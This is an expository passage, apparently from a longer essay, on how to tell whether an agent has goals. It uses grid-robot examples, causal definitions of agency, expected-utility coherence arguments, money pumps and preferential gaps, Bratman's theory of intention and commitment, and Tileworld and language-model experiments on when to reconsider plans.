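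It can also be hard to say whether a policy has changed. A frozen policy that always goes left won't follow the cheese to the right, but one that heads for wherever it sees cheese will. Similarly, a language model with fixed weights can read that someone has swapped a robot's controls and send the correct commands. Its policy stayed the same if "policy" means the complete rule from what it reads to what it does, but changed if the word means only how it uses the controls in this task. One commenter on the post doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. For telling goals from fixed plans, it makes sense to say the language model adapted, because the replanning robot's program never changes either.

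### A robot with its controls swapped

Suppose someone swaps two wires in each robot, so that "right" moves it left and "left" moves it right. All three start from A1 on the open grid. The plan robot sends "right" twice, bumps against the left edge both times, then goes up twice and finishes in A3. The rule robot and the replanning robot keep sending "right" and never leave A1. The plan robot finishes closest to C3, although it is the only one that never checks where it is.

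The replanning robot correctly works out that it should move to B1, but is wrong about which command will take it there. Suppose its program lists what each command does, and the owner corrects the two entries. The robot then sends left, left, up, up and reaches C3 in four moves. The other two robots have no such list to correct.

| Robot | Controls normal | Controls swapped | Controls swapped, owner corrects the list |
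|---|---|---|---|
| Plan robot | C3 | A3 | A3 (no list) |
| Rule robot | C3 | A1 | A1 (no list) |
| Replanning robot | C3 | A1 | C3 |

In the middle column, the replanning robot doesn't adapt because it doesn't know about the change, while the other two have no means of adapting. Kenton and colleagues allow for ignorance by requiring the agent to be aware of the change, and suggest that the mouse could become aware of it through repeated trials. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly judges an agent's behaviour against both the agent's beliefs and the true state of the world. Given what the replanning robot believed, its first command was sensible.

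A robot that could revise its own list might find the fault by itself, but this would be hard from A1, where the command for right has no effect whether someone has swapped the controls or the motor has failed. From B1, the same command would move the robot to A1 and reveal the swap.

Some agents never come across evidence of this kind. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes a people called the Aitions, who pray every morning and take the sunrise that follows as proof that their model of the world is correct. If they pray to make the sun rise, their praying has a goal, but it doesn't affect whether the sun rises. They won't discover this if they never miss a morning. An experimenter who only watched them might never see them adapt, and would learn more by persuading them to skip a prayer.

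Allowing for ignorance also creates a loophole. Whenever a system fails to adapt, someone who believes it has a goal can say it didn't know about the change. They could even say this of the rock. The experimenter should therefore decide beforehand how the system will get the information and how long it will have to respond. Even then, a system with a goal and the relevant information may be unable to combine them.

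### Degrees of adaptation

Kenton and colleagues' procedure classifies a variable as either a decision or not, whereas *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, treats adaptation as a matter of degree. It borrows a scale from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which agents adapt by evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. For example, a species may grow warmer fur over evolutionary time, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. The paper also proposes measuring how quickly an agent adapts to a change and how much its performance drops as a result.

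They suggest identifying an agent's goal from the changes it adapts to. Their example is Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler to keep his grass green. If someone replaces the grass with a type that needs less water and he then waters it less, he probably cares about the grass. If he knows about the new grass but waters it as much as before, he may be acting from habit or have some other reason to run the sprinkler. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, go further and again use causal models, this time to define the intention with which an agent acts. They use the definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement-learning agents and language models from their behaviour.

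*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) starts with two interacting systems, without assuming that either is an agent. Experimenters disturb each one and measure the effect on the other. Interaction alone isn't enough for agency, which depends on features of the two-way influence such as how lopsided, lasting and selective it is. The paper also shows how randomness can hide a response. Suppose a system receives yes or no as input, then repeats it if a fair coin lands tails and gives the opposite answer if it lands heads. Half its answers will be yes whatever the input, so comparing averages would show no effect. Yet for any given coin result, changing the input would always change the answer.

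Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, develop the causal definition into what they call *functional agency*. A system has functional agency if it

1. uses information from its environment to generate actions towards some objective,
2. can represent how actions relate to outcomes, and
3. adapts when that relationship changes, in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

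A thermostat fails the second and third conditions. The second condition is also stricter than Kenton and colleagues' definition, which concerns only how a system would behave. The third makes explicit something that their one-sentence definition leaves out. A robot that headed for a random corner whenever someone rewired its controls would change its policy, but not for the sake of any outcome. Kenton and colleagues exclude such a robot only by assuming that agents choose the best policy.

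Functional agency comes in degrees too, but Miehling and colleagues' scale differs from Dennett's. They put language models at the lowest level of adaptation, because a model that adjusts to a conversation doesn't change its internal parameters. MacDermott and colleagues had put them at the highest, because people can teach them things in a prompt. Miehling and colleagues also credit language models only with correlations between prompts and responses. That rating seems too low for a model that can read about swapped controls and then use them correctly, since it has to work out what each command will now do.

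The third condition also requires the observer to know the objective. Starting to go left after a change is an improvement if the mouse wants cheese, but may be a failure if it wants something else. An observer who could pick a new objective after every change could count almost any new behaviour as adaptation.

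## Checking that the changes fit one set of preferences

To avoid inventing a new objective after each change, an observer can look for one set of preferences that fits the agent's choices in every situation. If such a set exists, the choices are *coherent*. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk in economics and philosophy, makes this requirement precise. How much behaviour the requirement excludes depends on what the observer allows the preferences to be about.

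### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In this theory, the agent compares *lotteries*, which give each possible outcome a probability. A guaranteed outcome is a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1. The notation X ≽ Y means that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, if X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X. It is indifferent between them if both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X.

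John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem rests on four axioms, which Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists as follows:

1. *Completeness.* The agent can compare any two lotteries, so X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
2. *Transitivity.* If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is better. If X ≻ Y, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z for every probability *p* between 0 and 1.
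4. *Continuity.* Nothing is infinitely good or bad. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a *utility function* *u*, which gives each outcome *o* a number, such that

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ *p*X(*o*) *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ *p*Y(*o*) *u*(*o*).

Here *p*X(*o*) is the probability of *o* in lottery X, and each sum is an expected utility. Suppose a robot's utilities are 10 for finishing in C3, 4 for A3 and 0 for A1. An unreliable lift would take it to C3 with probability 0.5 and otherwise leave it in A1. The lift has an expected utility of 5, so the robot should prefer it to going to A3 for certain. If the lift worked less than 40 per cent of the time, the robot should prefer A3. Doubling all the utilities, or adding 100 to each, would describe the same preferences.

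The agent doesn't need to have these numbers stored anywhere. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If no other way of spending the money would save more lives, the administrator's choices must fit a constant price per life, apart from complications with options too large for the budget. An administrator might accept every option under $500,000 per life and reject every option over $600,000. If no options fall in between, these choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as $590,000, and the administrator may never have thought of either number.

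### Losing three euros a round

The usual argument for Transitivity is that an agent with cyclic preferences can lose money for nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, the drinker prefers the one with less sugar. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need *u*(one) > *u*(two) > *u*(three) > *u*(one).

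Suppose the drinker has a cup with one lump and will pay one euro to swap any cup for one they prefer. They pay a euro to swap one lump for three, another to swap three for two, and a third to swap two for one. This series of swaps is called a *money pump* because it leaves them with the same cup as before and three euros less. Nothing in their preferences stops them from repeating the swaps, and ten rounds would cost 30 euros.

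A drinker who knows about all three offers in advance can escape by reasoning backwards. They would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would mean trading three lumps for one. Since they prefer three, they would refuse the second swap. They therefore accept only the first, paying one euro to end up with three lumps, which they prefer to the original cup.

Gustafsson designs a different series of offers that works even on someone with this foresight. The drinker again starts with one lump and can first pay a euro to keep that cup and end the offers. If they refuse, they can have two lumps for free. If they refuse that too, they can have three lumps for free.

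At the last offer, the drinker would take three lumps. The second offer is therefore a choice between two lumps and three, and they would take two. This makes the first offer a choice between one lump for a euro and two lumps for free. If having one lump instead of two is worth more than a euro to them, they pay for a cup they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

### A utility function for the plan robot

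Rohin Shah, who compared the two tic-tac-toe programs, argues that every possible way of behaving maximises some utility function, so fitting one can't be a sign of having goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates Shah's argument with a creature that twitches on the ground. The creature may not care what its twitching leads to, but a utility function can still score that exact series of twitches highest.

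The construction uses *histories*, meaning whole sequences of situations and actions, instead of final outcomes. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the agent's next action. The utility function is

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent's policy is to do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent earns 1 at every step, which is the most anything could earn.

For the plan robot, *U* gives a point for each command that matches the list right, right, up, up. The robot scores 4 on the open grid. If someone blocks B1, it bumps into the block twice, goes up to A3 and still scores 4. In the same situation, the replanning robot goes up, right, right, up and reaches C3, but it scores 2 because only its second and fourth commands match the list.

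The axioms don't exclude *U*. Nothing on the grid happens by chance, so Independence and Continuity constrain almost nothing, and the other two axioms require only a consistent ranking. A ranking that puts the robot's actual history above all others is consistent. The plan robot, like any other machine, is therefore coherent in this sense.

Preferences over histories can also explain what looks like a money pump. The coffee drinker may enjoy swapping cups. Grace points out that people pay to travel to Paris and pay again to come home, but the airline hasn't money-pumped them, because they wanted the visit.

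Calling a series of choices incoherent always involves an assumption about what the agent might want. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange, and after three trades she has five apples and one orange. If apples are worth anything to her, her trading was self-defeating, because she would have had three more apples without it. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noticed that her trades make sense if she dislikes fruit. Her holdings were, in order, 8 apples and 1 orange, 0 and 3, 2 and 2, and 5 and 1. If an apple is worth −2 to her and an orange −7, these are worth −23, −21, −18 and −17, so every trade made her better off, even if she cares only about what she holds and not how she got it.

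Richard Ngo examined the disagreement between Shah and Yudkowsky in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and sided broadly with Shah. In a note added later, Ngo stood by the main argument but doubted that its two definitions were useful.

### Preferences over final cells

In a discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, John Wentworth objected that Shah's result depends on an uninteresting choice of what counts as an outcome. Wentworth also thought the argument was weaker if an observer knew what the system would do in other circumstances. Shah agreed that the requirement isn't empty in that case, but explained that the original claim was only that the axioms can't show that an agent has goals without some assumption about what it cares about.

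On the grid, the observer has to both restrict the preferences to final cells and look at several situations. Without the restriction, the *U* constructed above fits the plan robot wherever anyone puts the blocks. Even with it, a single run that ends in C3 fits every utility function that ranks C3 highest.

Suppose each robot starts from A1 and has four moves. A robot can use up spare moves by bumping against an edge, so it could finish in any cell of the open grid.

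| Blocked cell | Plan robot finishes in | Rule robot finishes in | Replanning robot finishes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C3 | C3 | C3 |
| B1 | A3 | C3 | C3 |
| C1 | B3 | C3 | C3 |
| C2 | C1 | C1 | C3 |

On the open grid, the plan robot finishes in C3 although it could have finished in A3. If it prefers one of the two cells, it must prefer C3. With B1 blocked, it finishes in A3 although it could have reached C3 by going up, right, right and up. By the same reasoning, it must prefer A3. No strict preference between the two cells fits both runs.

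The rule robot passes this comparison, but its choices reverse when someone blocks C2. It then stays in C1, although it could still reach C3 in four moves by another route. The replanning robot's choices throughout fit a single preference, which ranks C3 above every other cell.

### The toy theorem

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) prove a general result of this kind for settings where the current state and action determine the next state, and only the final state has value. Suppose a policy sometimes ends in state X when it could have reached Y, and at other times ends in Y when it could have reached X. The policy can be optimal only if X and Y are equally valuable. If such reversals link all the final states, the policy is optimal only if every final state has the same value, in which case the agent's actions don't affect the value it achieves.

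One example is a policy that always stays in its current state, though it could move to any other. From X it chooses X over Y, and from Y it chooses Y over X. It does this for every pair of states, so one set of preferences can explain its choices only if all states are equally valuable. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent trades or that anyone tries to exploit it, so the objection that real agents rarely meet a money pump doesn't apply.

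The result also holds for approximately optimal agents. If the plan robot always came within 0.1 of the best available utility, C3 and A3 could differ by at most 0.1.

The theorem leaves the plan robot with some possible preferences. The runs in the table require C3, A3, B3 and C1 to be equally valuable, but the other five cells could all be worth less. For example, a utility function that gives 1 to those four cells and 0 to the rest fits every run. An experimenter can make the robot finish in more places by blocking C3, or two cells at once. If B1 and A3 are both blocked, it ends in A2 although it could have reached C3. With enough such runs, every cell except A1 must have the same value. A1 is the exception because the robot ends there only when it has no way out. The only preference over cells that the experimenter could still attribute to the robot is a preference not to be in A1.

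### Knowledge, cost and indifference

As with the swapped controls, the reversal counts against a goal only if the robot knows about the change. Gustafsson sets the same requirement for money pumps, because losing to someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily irrational. Wentworth and Lorell say their proof fails completely if the agent is uncertain about the current state.

The reversal also depends on any value the moves themselves have. Wentworth and Lorell assign no value to the steps before the final state, because if an observer could give those steps whatever values it chose, any policy would be optimal for some set of values. However, a fixed penalty per move can't explain the plan robot's choices, since blocking B1 leaves C3 four moves away and A3 two moves away, as before. A strong dislike of going up before sending "right" twice would explain them, but that preference just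 restates the plan.

Indifference is harder to rule out. If the plan robot doesn't care whether it finishes in A3 or C3, its choices are consistent. The experimenter can test this by making C3 slightly better. A robot that was indifferent should now go to C3 whenever it can, provided it knows about the improvement. But the plan robot will still finish in A3 when someone blocks B1.

The reversal also disappears if finishing in A3 with B1 blocked is a different outcome from finishing in A3 on the open grid. The robot might prefer A3 when B1 is blocked and C3 when the grid is open. Gustafsson discusses a person who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, go to Rome than go mountaineering, and go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences form a cycle unless staying at home counts as a different outcome when the alternative is mountaineering, for instance because it feels cowardly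 only then. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when it would be irrational to care about the difference between them.

That solution suits a theory of how people ought to choose. It is less useful for finding out whether an unfamiliar machine has a strange goal, because the experimenter can't assume that the machine cares only about sensible things. The experimenter can still decide before the trials which differences between outcomes will count. For the robots, it is reasonable to count only differences in the final cell. The traveller to Paris starts and finishes at home, so the outcome would have to include having visited Paris.

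Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, avoids fixing the outcomes in advance. Fernandez accepts that a utility function exists for a twitching robot, but points out that it doesn't help anyone predict the next twitch, because they would have to know what the robot will do before they could write the function down. Fernandez proposes that a system seems goal-directed to an observer if the observer can best predict it by treating it as maximising expected utility. A chess program qualifies because it is much easier to predict its move by working out a good one than by calculating its code by hand.

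Shah replied that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something. Fernandez had already conceded that this version of the definition depends on the observer's abilities. The complaint is still fair for the *U* constructed for the plan robot, which predicts the robot's next command only because it contains the list of commands.

### Preferences with gaps

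The grid comparison assumes that a robot without a strict preference between two cells must be indifferent between them. Thornley argues that it could instead have a *preferential gap*, in which neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X holds. Someone indifferent between two pots, each holding ten dollar bills, will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar.

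Such a gap violates Completeness, so no utility function can represent the person's preferences. If the egg and the album had the same utility, the person would have to prefer the egg with a dollar to the album.

People with gaps might fall for a money pump, but nothing forces them to. Suppose someone has the egg and a dollar. They might swap both for the album, since they don't prefer what they have, and then swap the album for the egg alone. They would lose a dollar without ever choosing something they liked less than the alternative. Thornley proposes that they avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They would then keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar they gave up.

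Thornley proves that this rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and can predict its own later choices. Such an agent can therefore have incomplete preferences without being exploitable in this way. Thornley concludes that the threat of losing money gives little reason to expect advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility.

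Gustafsson assumes instead that whether a choice is rational should depend only on the options still available, not on what someone turned down earlier. Whether an agent may let its earlier choices bind it is a question about consistency over time. But as long as an agent could follow Thornley's rule, an observer who fails to exploit the agent can't conclude that its preferences are complete.

Thornley also argues that the theorems people cite in this debate don't show that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. The complete class theorem does concern policies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume Completeness. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is weaker than the claim Thornley rejects, because it covers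 only a world without chance, in which final states have numerical values.

Incomplete preferences may cause another problem. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that agents with such preferences will violate Transitivity if they follow any plausible decision theory that obeys the Never Worse Principle, which says that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The boxes were equally good before, since each had the same chance of containing either item, so the left box should now be better. But however the coin landed, the contents of the right box are no worse than those of the left, because a dollar doesn't settle the choice between the egg and the album. Under the principle, you therefore shouldn't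 disprefer the right box.

A defender of the plan robot could say that it has a gap between A3 and C3, since improving C3 doesn't change where it goes. But a person torn between an egg and an album would presumably choose the egg if it came with a million dollars, whereas no improvement to C3, however large, would change the plan robot's commands. A gap this large gives the observer no reason to talk about preferences.

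### Whether coherence leads to goals

Shah shows that a coherent agent needn't have goals. Grace accepts this, but argues that coherence still makes goals more likely. An agent's outward behaviour may fit some utility function while the preferences that produce it conflict. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. In the second couple, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are stationary, but the second couple has a reason to settle their disagreement and drive off.

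Grace applies this to an imaginary Assistant-Bot that buys gym memberships. It agrees to a membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by giving up everything except evening use. Its owner now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. If the bot made these choices because it wants its owner to have a good membership and to save money, but weighed the two inconsistently, it is wasting money by its own standards, even though an observer could invent a utility function that favours this exact sequence. The bot or its makers may correct the inconsistency, or less wasteful bots may replace it.

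Grace expects such corrections usually to make an agent more goal-directed. For example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red ball is more likely to settle on 12 than to start wanting one particular series of trades. Inconsistency also makes an agent less effective, just as two people who take turns driving toward different places won't get far toward either. Nate Soares makes a related argument that the ability to carry out long tasks goes together with wanting things.

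Ngo objected that nobody has yet explained what preferences inside an agent are. Grace suggests in a footnote that a mechanism might count as a preference if it tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, but this again defines preferences by behaviour. Ngo compared utility to health points in a computer game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and someone could prove theorems about those points, but the theorems wouldn't tell a doctor what makes a liver healthy.

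The objection is serious for Grace's argument as a prediction about all advanced agents. It is less serious for a particular case such as the parked cars, where the two couples differ whether or not anyone can define a preference. An experimenter could reveal the difference by offering both couples a trip to a place with mountains and a beach.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made people coherent. People persistently violate Independence in the Allais paradox, for example. Many prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery that gives $5 million with probability 0.10, $1 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. Yet the same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If *u*(nothing) is 0, the first choice requires

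0.11 × *u*($1 million) > 0.10 × *u*($5 million),

and the second requires the opposite.

The essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues from the human case that we shouldn't expect agents to be *strongly coherent*, which it defines as choosing actions that approximately maximise the expected value of a single, fixed utility function over states. It argues that this model predicts people and other animals badly, because their values influence their decisions more in some contexts than in others and their goals can change.

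A reply to *Contra strong coherence* defends the model for advanced AI, arguing that if a system has enough information about the world and can run commands on a computer, some action maximises the expected number of paperclips, a stock example of an arbitrary goal. But the existence of a best action doesn't show that any system will look for it, just as the plan robot doesn't look for the shortest route to C3 even though its grid has one.

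### Goals without a complete ranking

An agent can have goals without being fully coherent. The coffee drinker's preferences go in a circle, but the drinker still wants a pleasant cup without too much sugar. The person in the Allais paradox wants money and would go to some trouble to collect it. In both cases, the agent is inconsistent in how it makes trade-offs, but an observer can still predict a good deal from what the agent wants.

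*On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) suggests describing goals without utility functions. A *goal-model* is like an agent's model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function gives a number to every possible state of the world, usually based on a few simple features. Someone building a cathedral may have a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but no way to score every inferior cathedral or to say which gambles between them they would accept. They keep changing the building to bring it closer to their ideal.

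Ngo connects this with Abram Demski's distinction between *control* and *selection*. A guided rocket uses control, correcting its course by feedback without calculating how bad a miss of a given distance would be. Selection means comparing several options and choosing one. A school pupil who wants to run a large company is too far from that goal to steer towards it, and has to choose among careers by how likely each is to succeed. Ngo suggests that the standards for such choices may come from another process of control, in which people act to maintain an idea of who they are.

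Ngo admits that the proposal is still vague, partly because it isn't clear what a world-model is. A commenter offers the decision transformer as a simple working example. This AI system learns to predict how agents behave, and acts by predicting what an agent would do in a run that ends in success. It has no utility function and may be unable to estimate how likely it is to succeed, yet it often performs well. Its characteristic mistakes include confusing actions that cause success with actions that merely accompany it, and it doesn't always choose the action most likely to produce the outcome.

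The mark on the replanning robot's map is a very simple goal-model. It shows where the robot should finish but doesn't rank the other eight cells. If someone blocks C3, the robot stays where it is, whichever cell it started from. A utility function that gives C3 a value of 1 and every other cell 0 fits these choices. But if the owner put something slightly useful in B3 and left the mark on C3, the robot still wouldn't go to B3 when C3 was blocked, so it may have no preferences among the other cells at all. An experimenter testing whether the robot is pursuing C3 can leave that undecided and check only that it chooses C3 over the other cells whenever it knows a way there.

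## When an agent with a goal keeps to its plan

The replanning robot recalculates its route before every move, which takes little computation on a grid of nine cells. People face larger problems and think more slowly, so they usually settle on a plan and follow it, even after learning something that might have changed their minds. An observer who sees an agent ignore new information may therefore be watching either a machine like the plan robot or an agent that wants the outcome and does better by not reconsidering.

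### Partial plans

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the American philosopher Michael Bratman gives two reasons why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. Thinking takes time, and they may not have enough of it when they need to act. They also need to coordinate their actions with other people's and with their own later ones.

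For Bratman, an intention usually belongs to a *partial plan*, which settles some questions and leaves others open. In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but hasn't decided how to get to the airport. His plan requires him to solve that problem and rules out some solutions. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to meet an old friend then, so he compares a taxi with a bus. If he reconsidered flying home every time he thought about how to get to the airport, he would gain little from planning.

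The plan robot's four commands leave no details to fill in. By contrast, Bratman notes that someone who intends to hit a target and learns more about where it is will normally change how they mean to hit it. Their intention stays the same, much as Romeo's end stays fixed while his route varies.

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given what one knows so far. On that view, a person has no general reason to act on an intention once the judgment behind it turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this makes intentions too easy to drop, and he distinguishes three kinds of new information. You have to reconsider if you learn that you can't do what you intended, but not if you learn of a further reason to do it. The difficult cases are in between, such as when you arrive at the theatre and find that the tickets cost more than you expected,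 or learn on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby.

In these cases, reconsidering takes time and can disrupt other plans that people have built around the first one. Suppose the quartet would be worth 3 more to you than the play, but you would lose 5 in time and disrupted arrangements by reconsidering. Seeing the play is then reasonable, even though you would have picked the quartet if choosing from scratch.

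You can't work out whether reconsidering a plan is worthwhile without doing some of the thinking you were trying to avoid. Bratman argues that people rely on habits instead, and that these are reasonable if they serve the person well enough in the long run. Part of the benefit comes from being predictable. People are more likely to arrange lunch with you if they know you don't drop such arrangements lightly, and an author can justify the early sacrifices for a book by expecting to finish it. But Bratman says that you should reconsider the plan, whatever your habits, if doing so is obviously worthwhile and you have no special reason to distrust your judgement.

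### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent may also be tempted to drop a plan without learning anything new, because its preferences change over time. The axioms of expected utility concern preferences at a single time, so they don't determine whether the agent should follow its original plan or choose again at each step.

In *Sophisticated present bias*, Collins offers a choice between $100 next week and $110 in two weeks. Suppose someone values a sum 5 per cent less for each week of delay, and a further 5 per cent less if it isn't immediate. Today, the $110 is worth 110 × 0.95 × 0.95² = 94.31 to them and the $100 is worth 100 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25, so they prefer to wait for the larger sum. A week later, the $100 is immediate and worth the full 100, while the $110 is still a week away and worth 99.28, so they now prefer the $100.

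The example can also include a way to prevent the reversal. Today, the person can either lock in $108 in two weeks, giving up $2 to do so, or leave the choice open. If they leave it open, they choose next week between taking $100 immediately and waiting another week for $110.

| Result | Value today | Value next week |
|---|---|---|
| $100 next week | 90.25 | 100.00 |
| $108 in two weeks, locked in | 92.60 | 97.47 |
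| $110 in two weeks | 94.31 | 99.28 |

- A *naive* chooser adopts whichever plan looks best now and does the same again at the next step. They leave the choice open, intending to wait, and then take the $100.
- A *sophisticated* chooser predicts their own later choices by reasoning backwards, as the coffee drinker with foresight did. They see that they would take the $100, which is worth less to them today than the locked-in $108, so they lock it in.
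- A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it. They leave the choice open, wait, and receive $110.

An article by Strotz distinguished naive choosers from sophisticated ones. Edward McClennen, who later discussed the article in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), calls the naive ones myopic. Odysseus was sophisticated when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Such foresight may be uncommon. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment in which very few people were sophisticated. Most were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute.

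Judged by today's values, the resolute chooser does best and the naive one worst, although only the naive one of the three follows their current preference at every step. But someone who saw only the second week would see the resolute chooser turn down $100 in favour of something they now value at 99.28, as if they were carrying out a stored instruction. The replanning robot's behaviour can't reveal which type it is, because its preference for being in C3 is equally strong at every step.

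### The toxin puzzle

McClennen argues that resolute choice is rational, not just useful to those who can manage it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that he and David Gauthier think a rational agent deliberates in the way that best serves its concerns, even if this sometimes means passing over the best available action.

Their view has a consequence for a puzzle that Gregory Kavka invented in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you had the intention, you get the money in the morning, whether or not you later drink. By the afternoon, drinking can bring you only illness, so you can predict that you won't do it, and it is hard to intend something you know you won't do. A resolute chooser intends to drink,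 collects the million and then drinks.

McClennen thinks Bratman should accept this result. If habits of not reconsidering are reasonable because they help people coordinate with their later selves, then tonight's self and tomorrow's self have a coordination problem that such a habit would solve.

Bratman replies with an objection that J. J. C. Smart raised against following moral rules for the sake of their consequences. If you keep a rule only because keeping it usually has good results, it is "rule-worship" to keep it when you can see that breaking it would be better. By the afternoon, you can see that drinking the toxin would only make you ill. McClennen could answer that people who reason like this never get the million. That is a good reason to become someone who drinks, but it doesn't follow that drinking is reasonable once you have the money.

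Someone who rejects McClennen's answer to the toxin puzzle can still think that plans should withstand some temptations. In later work, Bratman asks whether the agent will regret, at the plan's end, having abandoned it. Someone who keeps spending their retirement savings will regret it, but someone who pours away the toxin won't. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans are so important even in cases of temptation. A person who is browsing the web instead of finishing a memo has to stop in time to finish it, but doesn't need to have planned when to stop. An agent may therefore pursue an outcome steadily without a detailed plan.

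Bratman makes an exception for machines. A person who drinks the toxin has to reconcile the policy of keeping to plans with what they can see at the time, but a designer only has to decide which policy works best in the long run. Bratman conjectures that a designer could reasonably build in a rule against reconsidering, even if the machine will sometimes keep to a plan when dropping it would obviously be better.

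### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

How often a machine should reconsider its plans is partly a question for experiment. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) outlined a design in which an agent's plans limit how much further reasoning it does. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated robot in an unpredictable, changing world, with adjustable settings for both the robot and the world. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best policy for when to reason to depend largely on the robot's world.

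Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared agents that reconsider their plans more or less often in a simplified Tileworld, where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear on a grid. A *bold* agent carries out its whole plan before it reconsiders, and a *cautious* one reconsiders after every step. They varied how fast the world changed and measured each agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest possible score. Bold agents were more effective when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time checking for changes that hadn't happened. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better, because bold agents kept heading for holes that had disappeared.

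As a simplified example, suppose a hole is eight moves away, each move takes one second and each round of thinking takes a quarter of a second. The bold agent thinks once and arrives after 8.25 seconds. The cautious agent thinks before every move and arrives after 10. But if the hole disappears just after the second move, the cautious agent can turn to another hole after 2.5 seconds, while the bold agent walks on until 8.25. Caution therefore adds 1.75 seconds to an undisturbed trip and saves 5.75 on a disturbed one, so it saves time on average if the hole disappears this way on more than about 23 per cent of trips. If each round of thinking takes a full second, the figure rises to about 58 per cent.

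An agent can also adjust its boldness as it goes. *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) describes a Tileworld agent that repeatedly compares the estimated value of thinking again with the value of carrying out the next step of its plan. It outperformed agents with fixed policies, but it knew in advance how its environment tended to change, which an agent in an unfamiliar place would have to learn.

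All these agents had the same goal, reaching holes, and differed only in when they thought about how to reach them. The bold agents' persistence was therefore not evidence that they lacked a goal.

### Language models that plan with missing information

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) made a similar comparison with language models. In the main task, a model had to fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms were connected. The researchers told the cautious version to rely only on connections it had observed, so it planned as far as an unexplored room, looked around and planned again. The bold version guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin and replanned only when the simulator rejected a move.

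Some bold runs also had statistics about the layouts, for example that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83 per cent of them. A mixed version started bold and became cautious after a set number of failures. The table gives averages for three models (DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B), each on 100 problems.

| Version | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Calls to the model per problem |
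|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100% | 0.04 | 4.37 |
| Bold, no statistics | 99–100% | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| Bold, with statistics | 100% | 1.53 | 2.53 |
| Bold then cautious, with statistics | 100% | 1.05 | 2.87 |

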